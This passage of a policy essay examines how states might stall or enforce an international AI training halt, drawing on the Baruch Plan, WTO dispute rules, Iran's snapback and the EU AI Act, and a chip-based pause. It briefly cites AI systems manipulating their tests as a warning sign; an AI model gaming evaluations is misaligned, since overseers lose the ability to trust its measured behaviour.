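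Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such threats will restrain states even without a treaty. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling of its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. They argue that a government that expects this will not make the bid. If they are right, P can be large even when the state concerned has a veto, because its rivals can sabotage the project without a vote.

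Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage AI projects would work like nuclear deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that a missile launch is easy to see, but intelligence agencies may miss a decisive advance in AI or see one where there is none. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), question whether the threat would be credible and whether sabotage would be effective enough. A company can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, and a government that fears attack can disperse or bury its data centres, which would also make them harder for inspectors to find.

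A halt threshold could remove some of the ambiguity that Arnold describes, because every government would learn from a finding at the same time that a line had been crossed. If the finding is stalled, they have to guess. Suppose China suspects that an American model is close to being uncontrollable. If a ruling is due in five days, waiting adds little risk. After six months without one, the model is probably more capable, copies of its weights may exist at sites Chinese intelligence does not know about, and the Americans have still not let anyone test it. Each month makes a later attack less likely to succeed, so Chinese officials who favour sabotage have a stronger case for acting soon. American officials might meanwhile regard the delay as ordinary legal work.

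There is little historical evidence that stalling an inquiry leads to the use of force. Israel destroyed the suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 before international inspectors had looked at it, so a stalled inquiry did not provoke that attack. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 after six years of disputed inspections, but also just after the IAEA Board had finally found Iran in non-compliance, so a finding does not guarantee restraint either. Neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons, whereas attacking a data centre in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, which makes covert sabotage more likely than bombing.

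Covert sabotage may not achieve much. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Iran also pointed to the damage from the 2025 attacks when it restricted inspections, and a state that found foreign malware in its data centres during a dispute over a halt would have a similar excuse to expel the assessor.

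## Can deadlines and different voting rules prevent stalling?

Stalling helps a state only if it gains enough time, so a treaty that capped the length of disputes would remove much of the reason to start one. Negotiators have tried to do this by abolishing vetoes, letting a ruling stand unless everyone rejects it, attaching automatic consequences to deadlines, and keeping an order in force while the accused contests it. The attempt to abolish the veto failed before it took effect. Letting rulings stand unless everyone rejected them and setting deadlines both shortened the steps they covered, but the losing governments then obstructed a different step.

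### Abolishing the veto

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium, and license and inspect the rest. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had. In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

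Baruch wanted no veto over punishments because a violator could get a bomb quickly. He thought another country would need several years to build one from scratch, but once the Authority had built peaceful plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. "To delay may be to die," he told the Commission. He wanted governments to fix the penalties in advance. His plan would also have made violations easy to establish, since anyone other than the Authority who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules. A fixed ban on large training runs has the same advantage.

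The speech went down well, but in private many delegates called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan at a closed meeting. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) stresses that the Authority would have stood outside the Security Council and decided by majority vote, and that the United States had the majority.

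The order in which each side would make concessions was as big an obstacle as the voting rule. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners. Under Gromyko's version, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs first and had little means of checking anyone else. Stalin was also building his own bomb. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Dropping the veto clause might therefore not have saved the plan.

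In December 1946 Molotov conceded that no state should be able to veto the inspectors' daily work, but he would not give up the veto over punishment. The Commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union vetoed it there in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

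Governments that hold a veto have to agree to abolish it, and they are most willing when they expect to win the votes. In 1946 the United States expected to win them, while the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted. Under a halt treaty, the United States would be the likely first target of a finding, so it would have the same reason to distrust a majority that the Soviet Union had then. The American side in 1946, led by Bernard Baruch, also had no good way to deal with a great power that ignored its punishment. According to Columbia Journalism School's *Creating the Postwar World*, a later list of American treaty points suggested that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence, which in practice meant war.

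### Reversing the vote

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the rules of world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. When one government accused another of breaking those rules, a panel of experts wrote a report, which took effect only if all members agreed to adopt it. *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* explains that this let the accused government block a ruling against itself. Raghavan (1993) reported that rulings "frequently remain blocked by the losing side".

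The WTO counts 136 reports issued under GATT, 96 adopted and 41 unadopted (these add up to 137, and the WTO does not explain why). Members considered 28 of the unadopted reports without adopting them, and these are the most likely to have been blocked. On that basis, losing governments blocked roughly a fifth to three-tenths of the rulings. The other losing governments let through rulings they could have blocked, perhaps because they expected to bring complaints themselves one day. Some panels may also have softened their reports to get them adopted.

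Since 1995 the WTO has used reverse consensus, under which a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Adoption is therefore practically automatic, but the rule covers only some steps of the dispute process.

| Step | Rule | What a losing or accused state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open a panel | Reverse consensus from the second request | Delay it by one meeting |
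| Adopt the panel's report | Reverse consensus, within 60 days | Appeal, which stops the adoption |
| Appoint appeal judges | Ordinary consensus | Refuse indefinitely |
| Adopt the appeal judges' report | Reverse consensus, within 30 days | Nothing, if there are judges to write one |

The delay at the first step, setting up a panel, is now short. Kanth's *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (2026) reports that India blocked a Chinese request for a panel on 22 May 2026 and that the panel was set up on 23 June. On 24 November the United States blocked a Brazilian request over two new American tariffs. iG's *EUA barram pedido do Brasil contra tarifaço na OMC* (2026) notes that Brazil can ask again on 17 December, when only a consensus against the panel could stop it. India gained 32 days and the United States 23, whereas under GATT a government could have kept blocking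 indefinitely.

American governments have used the gap in the third row at the WTO, whose Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. They complained that the judges had exceeded their mandate and ignored their own deadline for decisions, and they refused to approve new judges. Since 11 December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear cases. In June 2026 the United States blocked the appointments for the 98th time, against the wishes of 130 members. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reported the hundredth refusal on 25 September.

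A government that loses a WTO dispute can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which cannot meet, so the ruling does not take effect. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) cites the WTO's director of legal affairs, who counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. The encyclopedia article *Appellate Body* gives 32 by April 2025, so the two must be counting differently. In January 2026, a panel ruled against American tax credits for products made with domestic parts, in a case brought by China. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that the United States, which keeps the body closed, appealed to it the next month.

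The old veto has not fully returned, because many governments choose not to use it. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that in the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes. By then 61 members, including China and the EU but not the United States, had joined an arrangement that sends their appeals to arbitrators. Their disputes are still slow. EFA News' *EU and Colombia are friends again thanks to French fries* (2026) reports that Colombia imposed duties on European frozen chips in 2018, lost before both a panel and the arbitrators in 2022, and lifted the duties only in March 2026. The duties stayed in force during the dispute because a WTO complaint doesn't suspend the measure it challenges.

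A halt treaty that copied reverse consensus would also need to protect the steps around the vote. Judges and assessors could stay in office until someone replaced them, and budgets could roll over from year to year. A finding could also take effect if the appeal body had not decided within, say, thirty days. That rule would have prevented the United States from stalling rulings by leaving the Appellate Body empty. Letting mandates continue by default would likewise have kept the investigators for Syria and North Korea at work after Russia blocked their renewal.

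### Deadlines in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers set one deadline for letting inspectors into a suspected site and another for bringing back UN sanctions.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work, it first asked Iran for an explanation, with no time limit. Once it requested access to a site, the two had 14 days to reach an agreement. If they failed, a Joint Commission of eight members (Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU) had 7 days to tell Iran what to do, and Iran had 3 days to do it, for a total of 24 days. The commission needed only five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access by voting together.

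Critics of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal said its 24-day limit for settling disputes over access would give Iran time to clean up a site. Defenders replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove, as inspectors had shown in Syria when they found particles at a site nine months after Israel bombed it. This defense doesn't apply to AI, because a developer can delete a model's weights and logs in minutes.

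There is no public record that the Iran nuclear deal's Joint Commission ever voted on access. The five votes needed to require access depended on the United States, which left the deal in May 2018, and the remaining Western members had only four. When Iran kept inspectors out of two sites for about seven months in 2020, the dispute went to the IAEA's Board instead of through the deal's 24-day procedure. So the deadline did not shorten the delay in the dispute most like those its drafters had in mind.

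The sanctions deadline had more effect. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any party to the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. This procedure, known as snapback, let a permanent member use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block their return.

The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions on Iran through the snapback procedure, in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected that the United States could no longer use the procedure because it had left the nuclear deal. In September, the United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but almost every other government disregarded the announcement.

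Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese draft to delay the decision by six months also got four. The sanctions returned at the end of the next day, thirty days after the notice. They included an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium, limits on work on ballistic missiles, and asset freezes. The EU restored its own sanctions on 29 September.

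Iran, Russia and China denied that the snapback was valid. They argued that the Europeans had themselves broken the deal by failing to deliver its economic benefits, and had skipped the steps it required before notifying the Council. On 18 October, the original expiry date, the three governments told the UN that all the resolution's provisions had ended. Russia's ambassador said the snapback had happened for some countries but not for Russia. Russia also opposed reviving the committee and expert panel that had monitored the sanctions.

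The 30-day limit therefore prevented any stalling over the decision, and the obstruction moved to enforcement. The 30 days also came at the end of a case that had begun in 2019. Iran had a reason to hold out, because the Europeans would lose the power to restore sanctions after 18 October. They had offered to wait for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran agreed new inspection terms with the IAEA on 9 September, but disowned them after the sanctions returned on schedule, and the inspectors ended up with less access.

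Snapback could be useful in an AI treaty because it makes inaction favour the restriction. Under MIRI's November draft, an emergency change to the thresholds lapses after thirty days unless both powers approve it, whereas a snapback version would last until both voted to end it. Iran accepted such a clause in return for relief from sanctions that were hurting it badly, and neither the United States nor China is under comparable pressure.

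### An order that stands while a company contests it

The EU's AI Act already has a rule of this kind for companies. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue for an exception in the same notice, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. The article does not specify which duties apply while the Commission decides. But the Act treats the model as a systemic risk as soon as it passes the threshold, so the natural reading is that the duties apply until the company wins an exception.

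The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. The developer may then ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again. A halt treaty could use the same limits to prevent endless re-tests, although six months would be a long time for a developer whose model was harmless.

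No dispute under Article 52 has tested this publicly, but the EU's General Court has ruled on a similar law, the Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on the largest online platforms. In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a "gatekeeper" under that act. ByteDance sued and asked the court to suspend the designation in the meantime. The court refused in February 2024 and dismissed the main case that July. The lawsuit took about eight months, but ByteDance gained no delay because the designation stayed in force.

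This remedy comes closest to working, partly because it binds companies rather than states. The Commission can fine a developer or restrict its model in a market of about 450 million people, and EU courts can enforce the decision. The Commission cannot do this to the United States. The extra duties are also much lighter than a halt.

### Stopping the training during the dispute

A state acting in good faith might offer to pause the disputed run during a re-test. A treaty could also make that pause compulsory and keep the run stopped until the council decides. Delay would then hurt the state instead of helping it.

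Whether a compulsory stop is fair depends on how good the evidence is. Let p be the probability that the developer really crossed the threshold, H the harm done by a month's halt if it did not, and L the expected loss from a month's further training if it did. Stopping is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × H.

The test results worked out earlier, in which the council started with a one in five suspicion, give these break-even points.

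| Evidence so far | p | Stopping is better if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| An accusation only | 0.20 | 4 × H |
| One positive test | 0.69 | 0.45 × H |
| Two independent positive tests | 0.95 | 0.05 × H |

An accusation alone is a poor reason to stop a training run unless a month of dangerous training would do much more harm than a month of needless idleness. After one positive test, stopping makes sense even if the dangerous training would do only half as much harm as the idleness. People who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously would consider dangerous training far more harmful, and would stop the run on an accusation.

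Part of H can be estimated. Training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips. Roughly assuming that such a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, leaving 100,000 of them idle wastes about $144 million a month, or less if the company can use them for permitted work. A government would worry more about losing its lead. Finke thinks American models are seven months ahead, so a mistaken halt of one month would use up a seventh of that lead.

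The drawback is that stopping the run gives the accuser, instead of the accused, a reason to stall. If China could stop an American run for thirty days by filing a complaint, it could stop the run for almost a year by filing twelve in a row. It might also find reasons why the re-test should take longer.

Several rules could limit the abuse. The treaty could require a positive test by the assessor before any run stops, so that a rival's accusation alone is never enough. It could let the order lapse if the assessor did not report within four weeks, not counting days when the state concerned kept the testers out. Otherwise the state could keep them out until the order expired. The treaty could also require the accuser to stop its own largest run for the same period, which would leave the gap between the two countries roughly unchanged. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder deterrent: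 a government that abuses challenge inspections may have to pay for them. No government has ever requested such an inspection, so the drafters may have worried too much about frivolous accusations and too little about governments' reluctance to accuse anyone.

### Would a great power obey?

A quick order is of little use if the state ignores it. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine brought a case against Russia at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Eighteen days later the judges voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia had no veto in the court, and the procedure was faster than almost any that drafters of AI treaties could hope for, but Russia kept fighting.

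Great powers sometimes obey rulings they cannot veto. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against the tariffs on 10 November 2003, and he lifted them on 4 December, shortly before the EU was due to impose its own tariffs on American goods. But the steel tariffs had already protected American steelmakers for about twenty months, and the United States later made sure that the WTO's appeal judges could not rule against it again.

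Asking a government to halt its leading AI developers is probably closer to asking it to abandon an invasion than to asking it to drop steel tariffs. The United States obeyed the steel ruling because Europe had a specific penalty ready, the rules authorised it, and everyone knew when it would take effect. If a halt treaty had no such penalty, reverse consensus would produce quick findings but few halts.

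### Relying less on votes

Some proposals try to settle as much as possible before a dispute begins. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments need to agree only on a few early warning signs and on which development steps would slow or pause when the signs appear, before a model becomes dangerous. They can still disagree about values and how fast AI should develop. Her examples of warning signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computation. She accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly, but wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences that complying is the rational choice.

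Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The task force has no power to punish anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then become warier of those countries, so the penalty follows without a further vote. Great powers have less to fear from the lists. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put Russia on either list in the following two years, although Ukraine asked it to.

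Agreeing on warning signs in advance would leave less to argue about, but someone would still have to decide that a sign had appeared. Inspectors can measure a jump in computation from chips and electricity use. It is much harder to tell whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed this, even though the company had invited the testers in. An automatic halt would work best if it depended on the signs that are easiest to measure, even if they are not the ones that matter most.

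In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years that would depend on hardware. The plan would stop production of chips capable of training frontier models and replace them with inference-only chips, which can run an existing model but are of no practical use for training a new one. The new chips could also block models that had not passed a safety test. Two of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, explained the plan to Nautilus.

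Such a pause would need no finding against anyone. A government that wanted to resume training would first have to rebuild the means to do it, so delay would prolong the halt. Fithian thinks a few governments could enforce it because the chip supply chain is concentrated. One Dutch company makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes the machines' optics. China can build the next-best type of machine but still needs foreign parts.

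Governments would probably stall during the transition instead. Companies would keep their training chips until enough of the new chips existed. Meanwhile, inspectors would have to find and register nearly all the training chips and check that they were not training anything. A government could register its chips slowly or dispute which designs count as capable of training. Fithian says the tools for checking are still being developed and will take some time to become reliable.

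He is less worried about secret training because of its scale. Training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, or roughly 500,000 chip-months. A government that hid 5,000 chips would need about 100 months, or more than eight years, to repeat the run. Better algorithms would shorten this. If the computation needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, the government could wait about two years, train for under one, and match GPT-6 Astra in roughly three years. Progress in algorithms would probably slow during a pause, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large runs, but it would have to slow a great deal for the ten years to be safe.

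Holliday and Fithian studied only the case where the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is doing so. Fithian thinks that if one refused, others could slow it down considerably by withholding equipment but could not easily make it stop. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, but that a serious AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure could very quickly change what politicians consider reasonable.
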